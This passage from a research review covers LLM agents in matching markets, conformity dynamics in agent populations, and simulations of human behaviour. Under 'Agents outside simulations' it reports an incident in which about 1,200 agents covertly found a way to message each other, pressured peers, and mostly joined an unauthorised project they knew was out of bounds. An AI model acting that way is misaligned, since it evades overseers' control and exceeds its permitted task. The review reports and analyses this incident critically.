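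Huang, Chen and colleagues trained small models with a reward equal to their progress on the task minus half the leakage. In the 8-billion-parameter models, leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points and progress improved by up to 11 points. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way also did better on Li and Shi's benchmark than an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Li and Shi's method. But the leakage figures come from single replies, and an opponent could ask many questions, get a harmless answer to each, and combine what it learns.

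### Matching without bargaining

A central procedure can reduce such leaks, because agents send their users' preferences to the organiser instead of discussing them with the other side. The agent still has to learn these preferences. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), by Huang, Lock and colleagues, presents agents that question a bidder in ordinary language and submit bids to an auctioneer. With simulated bidders, the best version reached nearly efficient results with up to five times fewer questions than a standard method. The design assumes honest bids, but in many procedures a participant can gain by misreporting.

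Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, removes this incentive for one side of the market. It matches two groups without using prices, such as students and schools. Suppose three students apply to three schools with one place each:

| Student | Ranking of schools | School | Ranking of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill, Park, Lake | Park | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
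| Ben | Park, Hill, Lake | Hill | Ben, Ana, Cleo |
| Cleo | Park, Hill, Lake | Lake | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

The students submit their rankings, and the organiser then works through the applications:

1. Ana applies to Hill, while Ben and Cleo apply to Park. Park provisionally keeps Cleo and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Hill, which prefers Ben to Ana and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to Park, which prefers Ana to Cleo and rejects Cleo.
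4. Cleo applies to Hill, which keeps Ben, and then to Lake, which has a free place.

Ana goes to Park, Ben to Hill and Cleo to Lake. The result is stable, which means no student and school would both prefer each other to their current matches. Cleo would rather go to Park, for example, but Park prefers Ana.

Ben can't do better by submitting a false ranking. Ben would still get Hill by ranking it first, and would get Lake by ranking it above Hill. Because schools make only provisional choices, asking for a favourite first never makes a student lose a place further down the list. A procedure is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that applies, but not for the side that receives applications.

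The Boston mechanism, once used to assign school places in Boston, makes each acceptance final. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, Hill admits Ana and Park admits Cleo in the first round, which leaves Ben with Lake. If Ben instead ranks Hill first, Hill admits him. An agent that serves Ben well should therefore misreport his preferences.

Deferred acceptance can also be inefficient for students. Ana and Ben each got their second choice and would both gain by swapping places, but Park prefers Cleo to Ben, so the swap would be unstable. Cleo's application to Park led to the rejections of Ben and Ana without getting Cleo a place there. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) removes such an application and runs the procedure again. Ana then gets Hill, Ben gets Park, and Cleo still gets Lake. Unlike deferred acceptance, EADA is not strategy-proof, because some students can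 gain by misreporting their preferences in some markets.

### Whether agents submit their true rankings

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as applicants in markets with five participants on each side. The prompts presented the same markets as matches between workers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. Every agent received all the preferences and the rules. An agent counted as truthful only if it submitted its complete ranking unchanged.

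| Procedure | Strategy-proof for applicants | LLM agents truthful | People truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows compare the same two markets, with instructions taken from the human experiment. The human figures in the last row come from other experiments with different instructions. In other experiments on deferred acceptance, between 30% and 72% of people were truthful, even though honesty is always an optimal strategy. Many people apparently don't understand or trust the procedure. The agents were more honest under deferred acceptance than under EADA, as the incentives suggest, but people were more honest under EADA.

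Free negotiation worked less well. When agents met at random and talked, at most 60% of trials in any setting ended in a stable match, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, results varied more, and a few settings produced stable matches in nearly every trial.

These truthfulness rates measure how agents respond to rules, not how honest they are. Under the Boston mechanism, agents misreported much more often, and misreporting often got them a better match. Under EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, so some agents had either misunderstood the rules or misjudged an attempt to game them. In these rates, a harmless change at the bottom of a list also counts the same as one that loses the user a place.

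The agents may also have recognised the procedures. In their reasoning, they sometimes named the mechanism and its optimal strategy, although the prompt gave neither. But recognition can't explain all the results. Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities at different schools, is also well known and strategy-proof, yet Gemini was truthful under it in only about 70% to 90% of cases. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the incentives were identical. Testing agents on a procedure whose rules make honesty optimal in a way no textbook describes would show whether they can work out the best strategy themselves.

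## Conformity in large populations of agents

In a matching market, an organiser turns everyone's preferences into one result. Without an organiser, agents that only react to each other's choices can end up agreeing on something few of them would have picked.

Suppose that 100 agents each support option A or option B. Let m be the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports A. An agent that reconsiders chooses A with probability

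P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference, with positive values favouring A. The table shows the percentage of agents supporting A when β is 2 and every agent reconsiders once per round. It ignores random variation.

| Round | No preference, 55% start with A | No preference, 45% start with A | Preference for A (h = 0.2), 35% start with A | Preference for A (h = 0.2), 20% start with A |
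|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 17 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 50 | 14 |
| 3 | 82 | 18 | 69 | 11 |
| 4 | 93 | 7 | 91 | 9 |
| 5 | 97 | 3 | 98 | 8 |

In the first two columns, the starting majority decides the outcome, even though each agent's tendency to follow it is small. When 55% support A, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, only five points more often than if it copied another agent at random. The next round then starts from 60%, and the lead keeps growing. If β were 0.8, a 55% majority would attract only 54% of the agents, and the lead would fade.

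In the last two columns, an agent facing an even split would choose A 69% of the time. That preference is enough to bring a group over to A if it starts with 35% for A. But a group that starts with 20% for A gets stuck on B, even though every member leans towards A. The starting share that separates the two outcomes is about 28.5%.

### Groups stuck on their less favoured option

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that this formula, which physicists use for magnets, fits LLM agents well for almost every model and topic they tried. They simulated 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, a randomly chosen agent sees a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions and replies with the one it supports. The agent has no memory, and the prompt doesn't include its own current opinion. The experiment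 covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started out favoring biological sex classification, some groups still settled on self-identification, while others moved further towards classification. When 90% did, nearly all groups ended up favoring classification. But whatever the starting split, Gemma groups always chose renewable energy over fossil fuels, and Llama 3.1 8B groups always chose self-identification.

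According to the theory, a group can get stuck on its less favoured option only if β is above 1 and the preference h is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a group with h = 0.2 can get stuck. An agent exactly at this limit picks its favourite 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. For β = 3 that figure rises to 93%, so agents that follow strongly can get stuck on an option that very few of them would choose from an even split.

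More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the theory by starting groups with 95% of agents on the less favoured side. The limit correctly separated the topics on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the more favoured one.

The paper calls the stuck state "collective misalignment", which sounds worse than what it measured, since a group that leans towards cats and gets stuck on dogs would count as misaligned. The paper also estimates the agents' preferences from their replies to lists of peers, so a group's natural choice here means the choice it makes from an even split. That may differ from what its members would say if asked alone.

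The prompt probably encourages conformity too. It contains no question and no arguments, so an agent has little except the list to base its answer on. Five wordings of the prompt all produced the same S-shaped curve, but some moved a topic across the limit. The two commercial models also ran with little or no reasoning, and Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved individual conformity to a wrong majority. More reasoning might therefore free some of these groups from conformity, though nobody has tested this.

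Larger groups may get stuck more easily. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, the tendency to follow stayed the same or rose as groups grew, while the agents' own preference tended to weaken. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also found that the effect of group size is non-linear and differs between models. Above a critical size, its simulations matched a calculation that, like the one in the table, leaves out chance.

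### Tipping a group and leaving

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never change their opinion, and later removed them. Thirty-five stubborn agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents from self-identification to biological sex, and the group kept that position after the stubborn agents left, although its members had no memory. On energy, a group exposed to 225 stubborn agents returned to renewables once they left.

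The number of stubborn agents needed to tip a group depends on which way they push it. For the group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the researchers' equations give a tipping point of about 20 stubborn agents for every 50 ordinary ones to move it from A to B, but only two or three to move it back. The researchers report that fewer than 10% are enough in some cases, which would be much less alarming if those agents were pushing the group back towards what its members prefer.

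An agent responds to the list it sees, which may not reflect the real group. A few agents that post constantly could therefore have the influence of many, and someone could make up the list even if there were no other agents.

### A sharp threshold or a gradual rise

The sharp threshold that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert reported is the steep middle of a similar S-shaped curve. Their prompt does include an earlier answer attributed to the model, but they invented it. For instance, they tell the model that it previously answered "Yes" to a question about green energy and that 75% of its ten peers answered the opposite.

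The share of disagreeing peers at which Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer half the time depended on the type of question and the direction of the change. On questions about values, it was 85% for switching from "Yes" to "No" and 63% for switching from "No" to "Yes". On questions about attitudes, it was 63% for switching from "Yes" to "No" and 93% for switching from "No" to "Yes". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare the attitude pattern to human negativity bias, but the wording of the questions may be a simpler explanation. One attitude question asks whether the model's feeling towards green energy is positive "because of its financial benefits", and someone who likes green energy for the sake of the climate should answer no.

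Factual questions seem to produce a more gradual response. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of correct answers on a general knowledge test and four wrong peers reversed 22.8%, with a rise at every step. But these are averages over 23 models, and they would rise gradually even if each model had a sharp threshold in a different place.

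### Who sees whom

A threshold for switching answers can preserve a minority if every agent sees the same answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 100 Gemini agents in ten different networks and asked them the question about financial benefits. Half the agents switched from "Yes" when 55% of other agents disagreed, but half switched from "No" only when 95% disagreed. When 20% of agents started with "Yes", the agents in every network agreed on "No" within about five rounds, as these thresholds would predict.

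When 20% of agents started with "No", the fully connected network never reached agreement. Each "No" agent faced about 80% disagreement and each "Yes" agent about 20%, both below the thresholds at which they tend to switch, so few had reason to. In a lattice, where agents see only their nearest neighbours, the minority disappeared in every run, after 4.8 rounds on average. Some "No" agents probably had almost no neighbours who agreed with them, so they switched and left nearby "No" agents more isolated. This can't be the whole explanation, because two other networks in which agents also saw only some of the others never reached agreement.

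Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied both the network and the weight that agents put on their own view. Seven agents judge whether a claim from a fact-checking website is true or false, and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They then see their neighbours' judgements and judge again, for up to ten rounds. A formula combines the judgements into a score for "false":

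score = [α × p × y + (1 − α) × Σ pⱼyⱼ] ÷ [α × p + (1 − α) × Σ pⱼ]

Here y is 1 if the agent says "false" and 0 if it says "true", p is its confidence, and yⱼ and pⱼ are the corresponding values for neighbour j. The agent's new judgement is "false" if the score is at least 0.5. The weight α runs from 0, where only the neighbours count, to 1, where only the agent's own view counts. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, which was right 70% of the time working alone.

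| Weight on own view (α) | Accuracy, 2 neighbours | Rounds to agreement, 2 neighbours | Accuracy, 6 neighbours | Rounds to agreement, 6 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 6.4 | 74% | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 6.2 | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.7 | 82% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 5.1 | 85% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 78% | 5.0 | 80% | 2.9 |

Agents with more neighbours agreed faster and were more often right. They also made more confident mistakes, especially when α was low, because an early error could spread to everyone.

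At the same α, agents with more neighbours give their own view a smaller share of the total weight, so comparisons between networks also vary how much agents rely on themselves. If all agents are equally confident and α = 0.75, an agent's own view makes up 60% of the total weight when it has two neighbours, so they can't overrule it. With six neighbours, its own view makes up only a third, and five neighbours who disagree can overrule it.

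In the last row, α is 1, so the formula ignores the neighbours, yet these groups agreed fastest. The agents must have influenced each other through the prompt, which shows each agent its neighbours' judgements and reasons before it answers. α therefore controls how the formula treats an answer that the group may already have influenced. Han and colleagues write that a lower α can speed up agreement, but in their figures it slows agreement.

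### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* describes a naming game in which agents meet in random pairs, rather than seeing several peers at once as in the experiments so far. In each meeting, both agents pick a letter from a list, and each gains 100 points if the letters match or loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group. Populations of 24 still settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds, and populations of 200 did so about as quickly.

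Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference. With no memory, Llama 3.1 70B agents chose M over Q 50.8% of the time. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third meeting they chose M 56.3% of the time, and a small lead like this grows as more agents meet partners who use M.

Single agents treated the letters differently once they had a history. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The researchers describe the result as a collective bias without an individual one, but the group amplified a bias that each agent already had and that a test of first choices couldn't detect. Developers who want to predict a group's behaviour would therefore need to test single agents with many different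 histories.

This also helps explain why the committed minority needed to replace a convention ranged from 2% to 67%. Replacing a letter that the agents favoured took a larger minority than replacing one they didn't, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The 2% figure is a single agent in a population of 48. Those agents also remembered three meetings instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert. In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

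### Agents outside simulations

Little is known about conformity among agents doing real work. De Marzo and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where activity follows statistical patterns typical of human networks. These patterns don't show whether the agents change each other's opinions.

Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents formed a group identity and put strong pressure on each other to conform. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened during internal tests, not in a released product. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. They developed shared conventions, divided up work, and sometimes pressed each other to sacrifice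 their own tasks for the "collective". Over 90% of the agents active at the height of the episode joined an unauthorised group project, although they recognised it was out of bounds. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused.

This resembles conformity, but the agents shared a goal, and about 95% of them ran on the same model, so many could have made the same choice for the same reasons. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some settings. Measuring the influence of peers would require a comparison group of agents that learned about the project but not that others had joined. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to analyse most of the messages, and they warn that those agents made errors.

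### Copies of one model and groups of people

De Marzo and colleagues' theory describes a whole population of copies with one value of β and one of h. People vary much more. Almost a quarter of Asch's students never yielded to the majority, and people like them would act as stubborn agents in any large group. A population of copies has no permanent holdouts unless the experimenters add them or the agents have different instructions or histories.

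A varied group can also start a change that a group of identical agents would never begin. Suppose one person in a group of 20 will dissent whatever the others do, a second will join if there is one dissenter, a third if there are two, and so on. Eventually everyone dissents. If all 20 are copies that each need to see ten dissenters first, nobody dissents. But if ten of them are persuaded to dissent, the rest follow at once.

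Copies of a model also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. Han and colleagues found that groups mixing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o took longer to agree than groups running on either model alone. When one central agent made the final decision, it sided more often with copies of itself than with agents running on another model, even when the other model was more accurate. The researchers attribute this to a preference for familiar reasoning, but copies that make the same errors would agree more often even without that preference.

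Mixing models adds some variety, but perhaps less than one might expect. When De Marzo and colleagues compared the nine models' preferences across the 100 topics, most pairs tended to lean the same way.

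## Simulated people matched with real people

Most comparisons of LLM agents with people so far have used participants from a separate experiment, sometimes one run decades earlier. These comparisons can show whether the two groups have similar averages, but not whether an agent playing a particular person would do what that person did.

A simulation can match real people's behaviour at some levels and not at others. Suppose people rate their support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), read comments about it and then rate their support again.

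| Level | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether there is an effect, and which way it goes | The comments lower support |
| Size | How large the effect is | Support falls by 0.4 points on average |
| Distribution | How responses vary across people | Many people don't change at all, and a few change a lot |
| Individual | Which person responds in which way | One nurse keeps her view, and her neighbour drops his |
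| Process | Why they respond that way | The neighbour changes his mind because of a remark about cost |

In the trust game, for example, GPT-4 matched people on direction but not on size.

### One counterpart for each participant

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared people and agents one by one. They recruited 391 people in the UK, representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and asked them about basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and read three comments from a Reddit forum. They then rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Afterwards, they completed a survey about their background and personality.

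For every participant, the researchers gave six models a matching persona, the person's first rating, their familiarity with the topic and the same three comments. Each model then predicted the person's second rating and ranking, making 1,173 predictions per model.

| Model | Mean difference (person minus model) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
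| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Predictions that are too high cancel out predictions that are too low in the mean difference, but not in the mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error. GPT-5 Mini has the smallest mean difference and the second-largest mean absolute error. Its errors over 1,173 predictions on the five-point scale total about 961 points, roughly 487 from predictions that were too low and 474 from predictions that were too high. The difference between the two is 13 points, or about 0.01 per prediction.

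Only Llama's mean difference was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the other five models were accurate. Because Pohl and colleagues tested six models, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0083. This strict threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier for a model to pass by showing no significant difference. GPT-5.2 passed with a p-value of 0.017, which would have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Some models' errors on one topic also offset their errors on another, which reduced their mean difference.

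The absolute errors would be easier to interpret alongside a simple benchmark, such as a program that always repeats a person's first rating. Its error would equal the average size of people's real changes. Many people didn't change their rating, so this program might be hard to beat, and researchers would learn nothing new from a model that couldn't beat it.

### Too neutral, too changeable

For all six models, the distribution of final ratings differed significantly from that of the human ratings. The models mostly predicted too many neutral ratings and too few strong ones, although Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were partial exceptions.

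On every topic, people were also far more likely than the models to keep their first rating. When the models changed a rating, they moved it by less than people did, often by one point. Pohl and colleagues suspect that a model responds to the mention of a possible change as if it were a request for one. People may also have wanted to stand by a rating they had given themselves a few minutes earlier, whereas the model was responding to somebody else's rating. Deutsch and Gerard's students similarly stood by judgements they had written down.

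The models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues took each pair of comments and checked whether the person and the model had ranked them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 3

All six models averaged between −0.04 and 0.02, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random rankings average 0. Participants also disagreed with each other about the comments, so even a perfect forecast of the typical ranking might score only slightly above zero. Using one participant's ranking to predict that of another who read the same comments would show how much is predictable. The models consistently ranked certain comments highly whichever participant they were simulating, so their rankings seem to have depended mostly on the comments and little on the participant.

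### Why first opinions mattered more than personas

Pohl and colleagues then withheld the first ratings, so the models had to guess them from the persona and the person's familiarity with the topic. The models again guessed too few strong opinions. When they predicted second ratings from these guesses, the mean difference became significant for all six models (p < 0.0001).

Leaving out people's background and personality had no consistent effect on the mean difference, which went from 0.011 to −0.005 for GPT-5 Mini and from 0.055 to 0.073 for Qwen3. The mean difference can't show whether these details help, because they could improve many individual predictions without changing the average. Comparing the absolute error with and without them would show whether they do.

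Personas should also be expected to help little here because, apart from one employment category, no background or personality trait clearly predicted how people's ratings changed. Yet Claude's and Qwen3's predictions depended on how agreeable the person was, and GPT-5.2's depended on ethnicity and education, so a detailed persona can add errors. Wording also affected Gemini's predictions more than people's ratings. Gemini's predicted support for basic income fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour of it and by 0.05 when the statement was against it, while people's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36.

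The first rating helps partly because it is already close to the later rating of anyone who doesn't change their mind. If many people don't, good results with real first ratings may reflect the value of that data more than the model's ability to predict persuasion.

This is a problem for simulations with several rounds, where the model's prediction in one round becomes the agent's starting opinion in the next. Suppose people's ratings stay 1.2 points from neutral on average, but the model moves every rating 10% closer to neutral each round. The simulated average is then 1.08 points from neutral after one round, 0.71 after five and 0.42 after ten. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. They tested only one round, so nobody knows whether the errors grow like this or level off. Many simulations also start from random opinions, which introduces error in the first round.

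The excess of small changes may matter most for research on conformity. A simulation in which nearly everyone yields a little each round would leave out people like the students in Asch's experiments who never yielded.

### Group totals without the individuals behind them

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared a simulated group with a real one over many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player chooses one action towards all their neighbours in a network. If two neighbours cooperate, both get 7 points. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 10. If both defect, neither gets anything. The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

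The researchers tested nine open-weight models, whose cooperation rates varied widely, and continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average rate was closest to the human average. Its close match on group totals is therefore partly a result of that choice. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

The next table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated and the standard deviation, which measures how much that share varied between players. The grid had 625 places with four neighbours each, and the uneven network had 604 places with between two and 16 neighbours each.

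| Network | People: average | People: spread | LLM agents: average | LLM agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, same neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, neighbours reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Even the averages match only loosely, with gaps of 4 to 9 points. The agents varied much less than people in three of the four networks. On the grid with reshuffled neighbours, people varied more than four times as much.

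The agents also followed different rules from people. A person's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the relationship depended on whether the person had also cooperated. The agents' chance of cooperating often changed more steeply. Among agents on the fixed grid that had just defected, the trend was the reverse of the human one. Among those that had just cooperated, the chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points.

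Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random cut that error to about 26 points. The researchers also calculated what would happen if every player cooperated at random at the human average rate. In two of the four networks, this random play matched the human distribution of cooperation better than the LLM agents did. The comparison somewhat favours random play, because it was given the correct average.

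These differences matter when someone uses the simulation to plan a change. Two groups can both average 40% cooperation, one because every player cooperates 40% of the time and the other because 40% of players always cooperate and the rest never do. Excluding the persistent defectors would raise the average a lot in the second group, but excluding a few players from the first wouldn't change it.

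### Which published effects agents reproduce

Pohl and colleagues and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues each examined one kind of behaviour. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, used their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, to check 45 hypotheses from its 12 classic studies. Later research with people supports all 45. Each test gets an agreement score, which in its simplest form is

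agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

where h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and a is the same probability given the agents' data. If the human data leave no doubt and the agents' data make the effect only 13% likely, the score is 0.13. The full version treats an effect in the opposite direction as a separate outcome.

Agents tended either to reproduce an effect or to miss it entirely, with 25% of the scores above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and they were too large more often than too small.

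One effect the agents missed is framing. People tend to choose a sure outcome when a problem describes gains and to gamble when the same problem describes losses. The agents often chose the sure outcome in both cases. Like the students in Prentice and Miller's study of campus drinking, the agents rated their peers as more comfortable with drinking than themselves, but by only 0.63 points, compared with 1.71 for the students. A simulation built on such agents would understate the misperception behind pluralistic ignorance.

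However, the original studies may overstate some human effects. Prentice and Miller's result has a standardised size of 1.31, while three later sources that Liu and colleagues list give 0.44, 0.70 and 1.04. If agents reproduced the smallest of these, their effect would be less than half the published size. The agents' weaker effect could therefore be closer to the true human effect than it appears. Overstated human effects would not explain the many simulated effects that were too large.

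Describing the participants in more detail gave mixed results. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on another 15. Adding a life story to a basic persona improved agreement on 15 and worsened it on 11. A researcher can't tell in advance whether either change will help with a new hypothesis.

### What simulation is good for

A simulation can be useful even if it is wrong about many individuals. Human experiments take time and money, and some would be unethical. Researchers can try dozens of wordings on an LLM in an afternoon, then spend their budget on testing the best ones with people.

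Survey experiments provide good evidence for this use. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects. An earlier version, *AI Forecasting* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, which was at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Accuracy was also high for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 wasn't just recalling results.

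That is far better than in HumanStudy-Bench, where Liu and colleagues found that no agent's effect sizes correlated above 0.31 with the human ones. The tasks may explain much of the gap. Taking a survey means reading a text and answering a question, which language models do anyway. HumanStudy-Bench includes strategic games and has to convert very different statistics to one scale.

Even weak predictions can help in choosing what to test. Suppose a researcher has 20 possible messages whose real effects follow a bell curve. The message with the best prediction will on average be r × 1.87 standard deviations better than one chosen at random, where r is the correlation between predicted and real effects. The gain is 1.6 standard deviations with r = 0.85 and 0.6 with r = 0.31. However, the 0.85 comes from comparing effects across many experiments, and ranking similar messages within one experiment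 could be harder.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose combining simulated answers with real ones. They consider simulated samples unreliable as substitutes for people. One basic version of the combined method uses the following estimate:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those surveyed

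If a model predicts an average of 0.5 for 10,000 people, and the real answers from 500 of them average 0.1 below their predictions, the method lowers the estimate to 0.4. The real answers correct the model's bias, but the predictions add precision only if the model's individual errors vary less than people's answers do. GPT-5 Mini's large individual errors would therefore matter much more here than its near-zero mean difference.

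Models may also get better at simulating people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. In studies the best model had never seen, its predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human responses. Jacy Reese Anthis, lead author of a 2025 paper in favour of LLM simulations, says in Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* that another year of work by more researchers could improve the simulations substantially.

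Another approach is to start from real people's records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a pool of 10 million social media users for *SocioVerse*, which simulates elections, reactions to news and economic surveys. Posts can show what somebody already thinks about a topic, whereas Pohl and colleagues' models had to guess without that information. But about nine in ten of the users in the pool come from one platform, Rednote, and these users have fewer than five posts each on average. For most topics, the pool can offer little more than traits that software has inferred from a few posts.

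### Giving the agent better context

Some failures come from the prompt, as *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) shows with a shopping game in which a queue can reveal quality. Four players decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Each buyer waits one period, plus one more for each earlier buyer, and pays $1 per period. In one condition nobody knows the product's value, and in the other each player has a 50% chance of knowing it.

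When some players are informed about the product's quality, a queue suggests that the product is good. Suppose an uninformed player knows they are second and sees that the first player bought. An informed first player buys only a good product, while an uninformed one buys either kind, because the average value of $1.75 exceeds the $1 cost of waiting. The chance that the product is good is therefore two thirds, which raises its average value to $2.33, more than the second player's $2 waiting cost. If nobody is informed, the average value stays at $1.75 and the second player should decline. An empty queue suggests a bad product, since an uninformed first player would have bought.

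Human players respond to both signals. They buy less often at an empty queue when informed players are present, and a longer wait deters them less. GPT-4o agents given the original instructions showed neither effect. They always valued the product at $1.75, so they bought only when the queue was empty. Explaining both conditions made them buy less at an empty queue, but they still never joined a longer one. Both human effects appeared only when the researchers also told the agents to form an initial belief, consider what the observable cue suggests, and update the belief "with a mix of reasoning and intuition".

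Kong and colleagues found that agents also needed both kinds of help in a crowdfunding game, but that describing the experiment was enough for a simpler task of estimating demand. However, the instruction for the queue game nearly gives away the answer. Researchers who already know that people treat the queue as a signal can tell agents to look for one, but researchers testing a new theory don't know how people will reason. If they instruct agents to follow the theory, the agents' behavior can't provide independent evidence for it. A fairer test would fix one general instruction and apply it to experiments whose results the people who wrote it haven't seen.

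### Audits and coherent agents

Because prompts and models change the results so much, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes that the strength of a claim should depend on how thoroughly researchers have audited the simulation by varying it. Trying out an idea would need only a light audit, evidence about a mechanism a stronger one, and policy advice the strongest.

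A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), distinguishes changes that mean something in human terms from those that don't. The number of colleagues who object in a simulated staff meeting is part of the situation, so if changing it alters the outcome, the researcher has learned when the result holds. The order in which the prompt lists the agents' names has no such meaning, so if changing it alters the outcome, the result depends on the software. By this standard, the rarity of cascades in YS's groups is still weak evidence about how stable real norms are.

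An audit of outcomes can still miss agents that behave inconsistently. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) surveyed agents individually about a topic and their openness to persuasion, then paired them for a conversation. Another model scored how far they agreed, from 1 to 5. The agents ran on nine small open models with up to 12 billion parameters.

In detailed results for Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell, as expected, from 3.76 for pairs with identical preferences to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones. But pairs that both strongly liked something scored 4.8, while pairs that both strongly disliked it scored 2.6. Telling agents to take a firm stance made agents with opposing preferences agree slightly more, by 0.20 points. At most one of the nine models passed any given detailed test.

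The expected results come from psychological theories, though, not from people who had the same conversations. Two people who both dislike a tax may still argue about what is wrong with it. The scoring model might also mistake shared criticism of a topic for disagreement between the speakers. Scoring human pairs the same way would show how much of the gap between 4.8 and 2.6 is specific to LLMs.

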